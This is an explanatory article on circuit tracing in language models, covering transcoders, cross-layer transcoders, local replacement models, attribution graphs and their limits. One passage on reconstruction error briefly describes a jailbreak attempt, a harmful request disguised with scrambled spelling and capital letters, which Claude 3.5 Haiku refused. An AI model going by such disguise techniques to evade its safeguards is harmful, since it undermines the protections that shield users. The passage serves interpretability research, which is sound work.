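# Circuit tracing through replacement models, and how far a stand-in can be trusted as an instrument

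## Language models, features and why a stand-in is built

Circuit tracing is a technique for finding the internal steps a language model takes between a prompt and the next word. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into parts and processes a person can follow. Its best-known form comes from the company Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024. The researchers trace the steps in a second network rather than in the language model itself (the underlying model). They build this second network to imitate parts of the underlying model using pieces that are easier to understand.

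### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program around it picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Inside the model, each token of the prompt starts as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and at the end the model turns the vector at the last position into a score for each possible next token.

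Circuit tracing relies on the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running total, called the residual stream, which is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Researchers call this "reading from" and "writing to" the stream.

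Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads working in parallel, and for every position a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones (the attention pattern), then copies in a weighted mixture of what it finds there. MLP layers, short for multi-layer perceptron, transform information at a single position. An MLP multiplies its input vector by a matrix to get one number per neuron and passes each number through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. A second matrix then converts the neuron values into the vector that the layer adds to the stream. For one layer, in symbols:

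x_mid = x + attention(x and earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

To complete the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model has to carry information from the position of "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, and only attention can do that. One would expect an MLP to make the link from Dallas to Texas.

Because the stream is a sum, matrix multiplication is enough to calculate how much an earlier layer contributed to a later layer's input. This method fails inside the MLPs because they apply a nonlinear function. Elhage and his co-authors mostly studied models without MLP layers, and called this a major weakness of their work.

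### Why single neurons are hard to read

The texts that activate a single neuron in an MLP often have no common theme, which makes the obvious method of interpreting neurons one by one difficult. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

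The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share them. For example, a layer with two dimensions might have to keep track of three concepts: Korean text, citations and HTTP requests. Each concept gets an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two. Korean text points along (1, 0), citations along (−0.5, 0.87) and HTTP requests along (−0.5, −0.87). An input is stored as the sum of the arrows for the concepts present. A concept is read back by measuring how far the stored point lies along its arrow (the dot product) and setting negative results to zero, as a ReLU does.

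| Concepts present | Stored point | Readings for Korean, citation, HTTP | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Korean and citation | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is present, the reading is exact. When two are present, each is read at half strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that when all three are present in this arrangement, the arrows cancel, so no method of reading can distinguish that input from an empty one. The scheme therefore works well only if concepts rarely occur together. If each of the three occurs independently in one input in a hundred, only about one in a hundred of the non-empty inputs contains more than one concept. The two coordinates play the part of neurons here.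 The first is positive for Korean and negative for the other two concepts; the second is zero for Korean, positive for citations and negative for HTTP requests. Neither coordinate stands for anything a person would name, although the layer represents all three concepts well.

Trained networks do find such arrangements. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to squeeze five artificial concepts into two dimensions and recover them. When the concepts occurred often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the concepts were rare, it stored all five, and if they were also equally important, their arrows formed a regular pentagon. The authors thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

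A later experiment comes closer to real language. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at once, which made the neurons far easier to interpret. They then trained an ordinary, dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers. Each dense neuron drew 80 per cent of its activity from roughly 150 of the original neurons. One dense neuron mixed body parts after the word "own" with verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon".

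Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues give a simple counterexample in which each of two neurons starts out representing one concept, and the two concept directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both concepts, but the directions are still at right angles, so there is no superposition, and rotating them back gives each concept its own neuron again. With or without superposition, researchers have to find the directions worth naming, each of which is a particular mixture of neurons.

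### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

The standard tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input by way of a wide middle layer in which few units are active at a time. It approximates an activation vector x, taken from some fixed place in the model, as a sum

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a learned direction and each f says how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises two things: the squared difference between x and the sum, and the total size of the f values. The second penalty pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons, trained on activations from 8 billion data points, and concentrated on a run that split the 512 neurons into 4,096 units. Such a unit is a feature: something a dictionary method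 has learned (the set of directions is the "dictionary"), active on few inputs and often matching a concept a person can name.

A sparse autoencoder identifies the features present at one place in the model, but it doesn't show how the features before an MLP produce the features after it. All of the MLP's neurons lie between them, each with its own nonlinearity. Researchers can measure the influence of one feature on another for a single prompt, but the measurement holds only for that prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a feature for Polish surnames helps activate a later feature on one input. This result doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the later feature stays inactive on some inputs where the Polish surname feature is active.

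A transcoder has almost the same design and a different target. It receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output:

features z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

training loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · (sum of the features' activations)

Here x is the MLP's input, and training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b. The coefficient λ sets how much weight training gives to low activity relative to accuracy. The result is an MLP much wider than the original, with most of its units at zero on any given input. It imitates the original layer's computation and can take that layer's place.

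For circuits the gain lies in the arithmetic. Every transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream when active. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same position is then

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

Only the activation depends on the prompt, because the dot product is fixed once training ends. If the dot product is 0.4 and the earlier feature has activation 3, the contribution is 1.2. On a prompt where the earlier feature is inactive, the contribution is zero, but the 0.4 still describes how the two features connect. So one can compare two fixed numbers to study Polish and English surnames in general. Shi and colleagues caution that the formula measures a push towards activation but does not show that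 the later feature crosses its threshold. They also caution that the fixed number is a property of the transcoder, so it applies to the model only as far as the transcoder resembles the MLP.

Dunefsky and colleagues turned transcoders, which others had proposed but not explored in detail, into a method for finding circuits. They trained transcoders on language models of 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as sparse autoencoders at keeping predictions accurate with few active features. In a blind comparison of 50 features from each method, they judged 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable. They also tried to work out what a feature responds to from its circuit, without looking at the text. In one case, they correctly inferred that a feature responds to semicolons inside parenthetical citations.

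Transcoders have not done as well in every comparison. Shi and colleagues say the team behind Gemma Scope, an open collection of these tools for Google's Gemma 2 models, reported that transcoders did strictly worse than autoencoders across six layers of the 2-billion-parameter model. Tuning may explain some of the disagreement, since Dunefsky and colleagues chose the learning rate for both methods by testing it on transcoders.

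In most models nobody knows the true units, so comparisons like these rely on indirect measures. The story model of Korznikov and colleagues allows a direct comparison because its neurons provide a known answer. They trained a transcoder and an autoencoder on the same layer, with the right number of features and the right number active at once, and compared the learned directions with the real ones. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. They explain the difference by noting that an autoencoder can reach a low error with directions that are just convenient for describing the outputs, while a transcoder must also learn which inputs lead to which outputs.

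That is good evidence for preferring transcoders, but it also shows that a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output almost perfectly while recovering the parts only roughly. The normalised squared error of the output was only 0.01, yet a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The conditions were also far more favourable than those in any real model.

### The question a stand-in raises

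Two recent papers give reason to question whether a stand-in is necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits directly through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. On a test of subject–verb agreement, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost completely, which made neurons comparable to autoencoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 published transcoders and found that, in late layers, features closely matching a single neuron account for around half of all feature activity, and often more. With a small trained correction, the most active neurons matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did.

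These results weaken the case against neurons, but transcoders still capture some things that neurons miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to common two-word phrases. They found a transcoder feature that really responded to the phrase for about three quarters of the phrases, and a neuron that did so for almost none. They also found that features without a matching neuron vary more from one training run to the next. When a feature in the stand-in matches a neuron, it corresponds to an identifiable part of the underlying model. It is much less clear that the model contains any such part for the other features, which include many of the specific concepts that make transcoders attractive.

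Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with transcoders produces a replacement model. Anthropic's version uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers. Researchers use the replacement model to compute an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on a given prompt. Every arrow in that diagram describes the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their methods "study the model indirectly" and that the graphs provide hypotheses about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues likewise warn that the replacement "may use different mechanisms from the underlying model".

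So the graph describes the substitute, and conclusions drawn from it may not hold for the original model. Training gives some reason to think they do, since a transcoder has to match the MLP's outputs over a large body of text. But different methods can produce the same output, as when one pupil remembers that 12 × 7 is 84 and another adds up twelves. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish functional substitution, which means that the model still behaves the same with the reconstruction in place, from mechanistic faithfulness, which means that the account also predicts what happens under changes it was never fitted to. Training aims at something like functional substitution. That is not enough to support the claims that made circuit tracing well known, that models reason in several internal steps, plan ahead and share features across languages, because those claims are about how the original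 model gets to its answer.

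## The replacement model and the attribution graph

A single transcoder imitates one MLP layer. Tracing the computation on a whole prompt requires a stand-in for every MLP layer and a way to add up the parts' effects on one another. Ameisen and colleagues train one large transcoder that spans all the layers and replace the MLPs with it. They then adapt the resulting model to one prompt at a time, so that the influence of one feature on another can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

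### The cross-layer transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, has one set of features for each layer of the underlying model. A feature in layer 4, for example, reads the residual stream at the same point as the layer-4 MLP. It then contributes to the reconstructed output of that MLP and every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each.

The encoder for layer ℓ computes the feature activations:

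a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ)

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and each row of the matrix W_enc,ℓ is the encoder vector of one feature. Multiplying W_enc,ℓ by x_ℓ gives one number per feature, its pre-activation. JumpReLU sets pre-activations below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, a pre-activation of 0.4 becomes 0 and one of 0.9 stays 0.9.

The decoder adds up the contributions from all layers so far:

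ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ · a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ · a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ · a_ℓ

ŷ_ℓ is the CLT's reconstruction of y_ℓ, the true output of the MLP in layer ℓ. The matrix W_dec,2→ℓ holds the decoder vectors through which layer-2 features write to layer ℓ. The reconstruction in layer 3 has three terms, one each for the features of layers 1, 2 and 3.

Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

reconstruction loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

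sparsity penalty = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,ℓ,i‖ · a_ℓ,i)

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the true and reconstructed MLP outputs, summed over all layers. The CLT therefore has to match the output of every MLP, not only the model's final output. In the penalty, i runs over the features of layer ℓ, a_ℓ,i is the activation of feature i, and ‖W_dec,ℓ,i‖ is the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors. As in an ordinary transcoder, λ weighs the penalty against accuracy, while c sets how soon the penalty levels off.

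The tanh function rises from 0 and flattens out at 1. For example, tanh(0.5) is 0.46, tanh(3) is 0.995 and tanh(6) is 1.000 to three decimals. A very active feature therefore adds hardly more to the penalty than a fairly active one, and the penalty is close to a count of the active features. If the penalty were the plain sum of activations, a feature's contribution would double whenever its activation doubled. The penalty includes the decoder length because training could otherwise halve a feature's activations and double its decoder vectors, which would lower the penalty and leave the output unchanged.

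Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small 18-layer research model called 18L. All layers of a CLT train together on activations recorded from the underlying model. The largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features and was trained on about 3 billion tokens. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion. In these CLTs, an average of 88 features were active per token for 18L and 235 for Haiku.

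### One output layer or many

The transcoders Dunefsky et al. used write only to the layer they read from. One such transcoder for each MLP makes up the per-layer alternative (PLTs). A PLT keeps only the last term of the decoder equation, W_dec,ℓ→ℓ · a_ℓ, so it is a special case of the CLT.

The extra terms take a lot of compute. 18L has no MLP in its first layer, which leaves 17 to reconstruct. PLTs need 17 decoder matrices, and a CLT needs 17 + 16 + … + 1 = 153. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the open 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take roughly 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800. Outside Anthropic, *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports training a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on the 16-layer Llama 3.2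 1B in 17 hours on eight such chips, which required compressing the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to around 4.

The money spent on a CLT buys a shorter graph. In many language models the residual stream grows as it passes through the layers, so successive layers repeat and strengthen information that later additions would otherwise drown out. PLTs represent each repetition with a new feature, which fills the graph with near-copies that activate one another in sequence. A CLT can represent all the repetitions with one feature that writes to many layers. On a prompt asking for an analogy between capital cities, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps long with PLTs and 2.3 with a CLT. Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may skip steps that the underlying model takes.

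Whether the advantage of CLTs over PLTs justifies the extra resources they need depends on the user. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs were better on some measures and comparable on others. *Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, later compared the designs on GPT-2, a small, old open model. It reports that CLTs generally captured more of the computation at a given number of active features, even with roughly equal parameter counts, but that PLTs were not dramatically worse. The researchers also tried two designs that need fewer resources and were meant to recover the CLT's advantage, but neither outperformed the CLT.

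In practice, the choice between the two kinds of transcoder often depends on which is available. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that builds graphs from either kind. Its documentation lists both for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but only PLTs for the Qwen-3 and Gemma 3 families. Graphs of different models may therefore differ partly because their transcoders have different designs. Individual neurons can also serve as nodes, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* includes graphs built from the MLP neurons of Gemma 3 27B. Using the full set of neurons leaves no reconstruction error, but far more neurons than transcoder features are active on any one prompt.

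### The full replacement model

The replacement model runs like the underlying model, except that it uses the trained CLT in place of the MLPs. At every layer, it computes the activations of that layer's features from the stream entering the MLP, then inserts the reconstruction ŷ_ℓ where the MLP's output would go. Attention layers work as before and compute their patterns from whatever stream they receive.

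The CLT's encoders were trained on the true residual stream of the underlying model, but in the replacement model, every encoder after the first replaced layer reads a stream that already contains errors from earlier layers. Suppose a layer-2 feature has a threshold of 1.0 and its pre-activation on the true stream is 1.05. A small error from layer 1 can lower this to 0.98, which switches the feature off entirely. Its contribution then disappears from every later layer, which may cause further errors there. The distorted stream may also make an attention head attend to the wrong token.

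*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls an evaluation "clean-input" if each encoder reads the original model's stream, and "error-propagating" if it reads the stream with all earlier errors in it. Another protocol replaces only one layer. If a transcoder copied each MLP's computation exactly, the protocols would give similar results. A transcoder that does well on clean inputs but badly on its own outputs matches the layer well on the inputs it was trained on, but is not a general substitute for it.

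The full replacement model is therefore a demanding test. With the largest CLT for 18L, the replacement model's top prediction matches the underlying model's on only about half of a set of test prompts. Image models show a similar pattern. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier stayed close to its normal accuracy when either CLTs or PLTs replaced its late layers, but became less accurate when they replaced all layers for all parts of the image.

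### The local replacement model

The full replacement model gives the wrong answer half the time, so a graph of it would be a poor explanation of the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues instead build and trace a local replacement model for each prompt. To build it, they run the underlying model once on the prompt in the ordinary way, record three things from that run, and hold them constant.

They copy the attention patterns. If a head at the end of the prompt gave a weight of 0.3 to the word "Dallas", it keeps that weight whatever happens to the features. They also copy the normalisation denominators. Before a layer reads the stream, the model rescales it to a standard size by dividing by a number that depends on the stream itself, and in the local model this number stays at its recorded value. Lastly, at every layer and every token position, they add an error term:

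e_ℓ = y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ

The error term e_ℓ is the part of the MLP's true output at layer ℓ that the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) did not reconstruct on this prompt. The local replacement model adds e_ℓ to the CLT's reconstruction ŷ_ℓ and writes the sum to the residual stream.

| | Full replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| In place of each MLP output | Reconstruction from features | Reconstruction plus a stored error |
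| Attention patterns | Computed from its own stream | Copied from the underlying model's run |
| Normalisation denominators | Computed from its own stream | Copied from the underlying model's run |
| Prompts it applies to | Any | The one it was built for |
| Output on that prompt | Approximate, often wrong | Identical to the underlying model's |

Freezing attention and normalisation removes two of the model's nonlinearities, and the transcoder has already replaced a third, the one inside the MLP. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's JumpReLU threshold. Everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is now addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. The local replacement model is in effect a very large, simple network. The prompt's tokens are its input, the active features at all positions are its neurons, and the errors act like constant biases.

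The drawback is that frozen attention is treated as given, so the graph doesn't explain it. A graph can show that information about "Dallas" reached the end of the prompt and which features it affected there, but not why the head attended to "Dallas".

### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model on one prompt. It has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors, and the scores (logits) of the most likely next tokens. A feature has a separate node for each position where it is active. The library of Hanna and colleagues includes output nodes for the ten most likely tokens, or for fewer if they cover 95 per cent of the probability.

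An arrow, or edge, runs from a source node s to a target node t and has the weight

A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

where a_s is the activation of the source feature and w_s→t is the virtual weight between the two. It is "virtual" because the underlying model contains no such number. A researcher gets it by following every route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector that does not pass through another feature, and adding up the results.

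Suppose a source feature reads at layer 2 and has an activation of 2, and a target feature reads at layer 4 at the same token position. The source writes to layer 2 and every later layer, but only its writes to layers 2 and 3 come before the point where the target reads. If the dot products of the source's decoder vectors for those two layers with the target's encoder vector are 0.3 and 0.1, the virtual weight is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and the edge weight is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

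If the target is instead at a later position, the route has to go through an attention head. In this example, one head provides the only connection, and it gives the source position an attention weight of 0.5. The head also multiplies what it copies by a fixed matrix. After this multiplication, the source's decoder vector has a dot product of 0.6 with the target's encoder vector. The virtual weight is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the edge weight is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The attention weight of 0.5 is specific to this prompt, so virtual weights that run through attention change from prompt to prompt, unlike those that run only through the residual stream.

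Edges from token and error nodes work the same way, except that these nodes have a fixed vector instead of an activation and a decoder. Error nodes are constants with only outgoing edges, so the graph does not show where the errors come from.

Because everything between features is linear, the incoming edges of a feature add up to its pre-activation:

h_t = Σ_s A_s→t = Σ_s a_s × w_s→t

The sum runs over all nodes in earlier layers at the same or an earlier position, with a_s set to 1 for tokens and errors. (Transcoders that have a constant in the encoder, like those of Draye and colleagues, add this constant to the sum.) Suppose a feature receives 1.5 from a token, 0.8 from one feature, −0.4 from another and 0.3 from an error node. Its pre-activation is 2.2. If its threshold is 1.0, its activation is also 2.2, and this value is used to compute the weights of its outgoing edges. The sum counts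 every contribution exactly once, which makes the graph attractive as an explanation, because it shows what raised and what lowered each active feature's pre-activation.

Computing all this is fast. One backward pass through the network, the operation that computes gradients during training, gives all the incoming edges of one target node. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features and needed seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

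Virtual weights through the residual stream are the same for every prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues found them hard to read directly because of interference. Millions of features share the stream, so almost any two have some virtual weight between them, even if they are never active together. Many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games were to features with no clear relation to games. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a significant share of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active at the same time. A graph for a single prompt avoids this problem because each weight is multiplied by the source feature's activation, which is zero when the feature is inactive. Weighting each connection by how often the two features are active together also helped, though it made some extremely small weights look important.

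### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Most of them hardly matter, and Ameisen and colleagues remove them by estimating how much each node affects the output along all paths.

They first replace every edge weight by its absolute value and divide it by the total for its target, so that the inputs of every node sum to 1. Call the resulting table of shares A. An entry of A gives the influence of one node on another in one step; A², the table multiplied by itself, gives the influence in two steps, and so on. The total is

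B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Information only flows forward through the layers, so the sum ends after finitely many steps. The influence of a node on the output is its entry in B for each output token, averaged with the tokens' probabilities as weights.

To illustrate the ranking, suppose an output receives 3 from feature F and −1 from feature G. The method counts suppression and support alike, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. F in turn receives 3 from feature H and 1 from feature K, which also gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25. H therefore has an influence of 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56 on the output, and K has 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19. The order is F, H, G, K, with H above G even though G connects directly to the output and H does not.

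By default the algorithm keeps the top nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the total influence, and then the top edges that account for about 98 per cent of what is left. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. On one prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, while a threshold of 95 per cent left 236. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, looking for graphs small enough to read that still contained the important paths, and they call the choice arbitrary.

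A graph can also be small because its transcoder allows few active features. In the joint report from the five organisations, Lindsey and colleagues compared this approach with pruning and found that a combination works best. They recommend training a transcoder with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the graph to size.

### Supernodes and the acronym that ends in "DAG"

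A pruned graph is still a network of numbered features, which a researcher has to label and arrange. The researcher labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it promotes. This is easiest near the input, where features respond to particular words, and near the output, where they promote particular words. The features in between are more abstract and harder to label.

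Several features often do the same job on a given prompt, so the researcher merges them into a supernode. An arrow between two supernodes represents the average of the connections between their members, with less weight on members that receive most of their input from within their own supernode.

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with a prompt about an invented organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The model, 18L, continues with "DAG", completing the acronym NDAG. Since the organisation doesn't exist, the model can't have memorised the answer and has to construct it from the words. "DAG" is a single token, so the model produces all three letters in one step.

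Three features that respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts are active on the word "Digital". Their differences might matter in general text, but for an acronym only the initial D matters. All three also have positive edges to the same later nodes, so they are merged into one supernode. The features for "Analytics" and "Group" are merged in the same way.

The simplified graph has three main paths, one from each word. The "Digital" supernode supports "say D_", a group of six features that promote tokens beginning with D. "Analytics" supports "say _A", a single feature for tokens with A in second place, and "Group" supports features that promote a G. Attention carries the information from each word to the end of the prompt, where the transcoder features amplify it. The paths from "Digital" and "Analytics" meet in the supernode "say DA_", and then all three paths lead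 to "say DAG", which raises the score of the token "DAG". These last stages are in layer 13 and beyond.

Some arrows go from a word's supernode to the output with no other feature in between. They represent information that attention heads copy to the last position, where it raises the output's score by itself. Other features, which respond to being inside an acronym and to an N at the start of one, also support the output. This makes sense because the model has to detect that an acronym is due and that the prompt already contains its first letter.

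The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The paper's hypothesis is that the word matters mainly by affecting where attention heads attend, which the graph would not show because the attention patterns are frozen. A missing arrow can mean that a word played no part, or that it played a part the method does not record.

The graph gives a plausible account of how the letters come together, and it is specific enough to test. Ameisen and colleagues tested it by suppressing supernodes inside 18L and found, for example, that "say DA_" weakened when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics". But the finished diagram also reflects a good deal of human judgement, because the researchers decided which nodes to show, what to call them and which to merge. They say that their diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem"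 in a graph about addition, and they do not measure how coherent their supernodes are. Labels can also be wrong. In their work on arithmetic, where they could check a feature against every pair of two-digit numbers, they found that a feature they had thought represented results ending in 5 actually represented adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

Automatic grouping would make this step easier to repeat. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors or by their connections, but found no automatic method good enough for all the groupings they needed. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model label and group the features, and describes the results as useful. The evidence so far comes from one model and 15 reference graphs. The procedure also ignores each feature's position and the edges between features, both of which a human researcher would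 use.

### Why the local model always agrees

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the underlying model on its prompt. Accounts of the method tend to mention this match, which sounds like strong evidence that the stand-in is good. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that the local model can match the original's activations exactly. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to a diffusion model, reports a match up to rounding error.

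A small calculation shows how little the match proves. Suppose that on some prompt an MLP's true output is (3.0, 1.0) and that the transcoder reconstructs it as (2.4, 1.2). The error is the difference, (0.6, −0.2). A later feature reads this part of the stream with the weights (1, 0.5). From the transcoder's features it receives

2.4 × 1 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 3.0

and from the error node

0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5

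which makes 3.5 in all. In the underlying model it would receive 3.0 × 1 + 1.0 × 0.5, which is also 3.5.

Now replace the transcoder with one that outputs zero whatever it reads. The error is then the whole MLP output, (3.0, 1.0). The later feature gets nothing from features and 3.5 from the error node, and the total is the same. A transcoder that produced nonsense would do just as well:

| Transcoder's output | Error added back | From features | From the error | Total |
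|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.0, 1.0) | (0, 0) | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| (2.4, 1.2) | (0.6, −0.2) | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| (0, 0) | (3.0, 1.0) | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| (−3.0, 9.0) | (6.0, −8.0) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The local replacement model matches the original model exactly on the prompt because researchers add the error y − ŷ to the transcoder's output ŷ, which gives the true MLP output y for every possible ŷ. The stream leaving the first layer is therefore the true one. The next attention layer uses the recorded patterns and passes on the true result, so the next MLP position also receives its true input, and the same reasoning applies at every layer up to the final output. This exact agreement follows from how researchers build the local model, however poor the transcoder is, so it is no evidence that the model is faithful.

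The same goes for the rule that a feature's incoming edges add up to its pre-activation. The contributions add up to the right total in every row of the table. Hanna and Ameisen rightly describe the direct effects in their graphs as exact, given the frozen attention patterns and denominators, but they are exact only within the local replacement model. In the last row, the graph would correctly show that the later feature received 1.5 from the transcoder's features, even though those features would have nothing to do with how the underlying model works.

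Adding the errors back is still worthwhile. It gives every feature the input it would have had in the underlying model, so mistakes in layer 1 don't carry over to layer 10. It also makes the failure visible in the graph, where an error node supplies one seventh of the total in the second row and all of it in the third. The error node's share is not a safe guide to quality, however, since it is smaller for the nonsense transcoder than for the one that outputs zero.

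The stand-ins all match the underlying model exactly until something changes, and then they can differ. Suppose a researcher alters an earlier feature, and the MLP's true output moves from (3.0, 1.0) to (4.0, 1.0). In the underlying model, the later feature now receives 4.5. In the local model, the error node stays fixed at (0.6, −0.2). If the transcoder's output changes by the same amount as the MLP's, from (2.4, 1.2) to (3.4, 1.2), the later feature receives 4.0 + 0.5 = 4.5, which is correct. If it moves in the opposite direction, to (1.4, 1.2), the feature receives 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5. With the transcoder that always outputs zero, the feature still receives 3.5.

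Ameisen and colleagues use responses to such changes to measure mechanistic faithfulness. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that closely matches a complicated function near a chosen point but becomes less accurate further away. The comparison is a little generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation also has the same slope as the function at that point, so it predicts the effect of small changes. The local replacement model is guaranteed to have the right value on the prompt but not the right slope, so it can match the original model exactly on a prompt and still mispredict the effect of even a very small change.

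## What the graph leaves out and how the gap is measured

An attribution graph leaves three parts of the underlying model's computation unexplained. It doesn't explain the reconstruction errors or the attention patterns, because researchers build the local replacement model with the errors as constants and the attention patterns copied from the underlying model. It also leaves out inactive features, even those that matter because something switched them off.

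### Reconstruction error

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues call the computation hidden in this way "dark matter". They attribute it partly to the size of the dictionary, since even millions of features do not cover every concept a model might represent.

The researchers' clearest example is an attempted jailbreak that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, a harmful request disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Features related to refusal were active at the end of the prompt, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. The text looked very different from most of the transcoder's training data, and a transcoder is likely to do badly on such input. This is a serious limitation for studying how models respond to attacks, since attacks often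 use unusual text.

Larger dictionaries narrow the gap, but slowly. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Each doubling of the number of features lowered the unexplained share of variance in the MLP outputs by about 11 per cent of its previous value. Their main CLT, with 32,768 features per layer, left 27 per cent unexplained. If the trend continued far beyond the sizes they tested, reaching 10 per cent would take about nine more doublings, or some 500 times as many features.

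Larger dictionaries also tend to have narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. The features became less general as the CLT grew. A researcher who reduces the error by enlarging the dictionary may therefore have more narrow features to piece together.

### Attention taken as given

The method freezes the attention patterns, so the graph does not show why a head attended where it did. It also does not show which heads contributed to an edge, because the edge weight is a sum over all heads.

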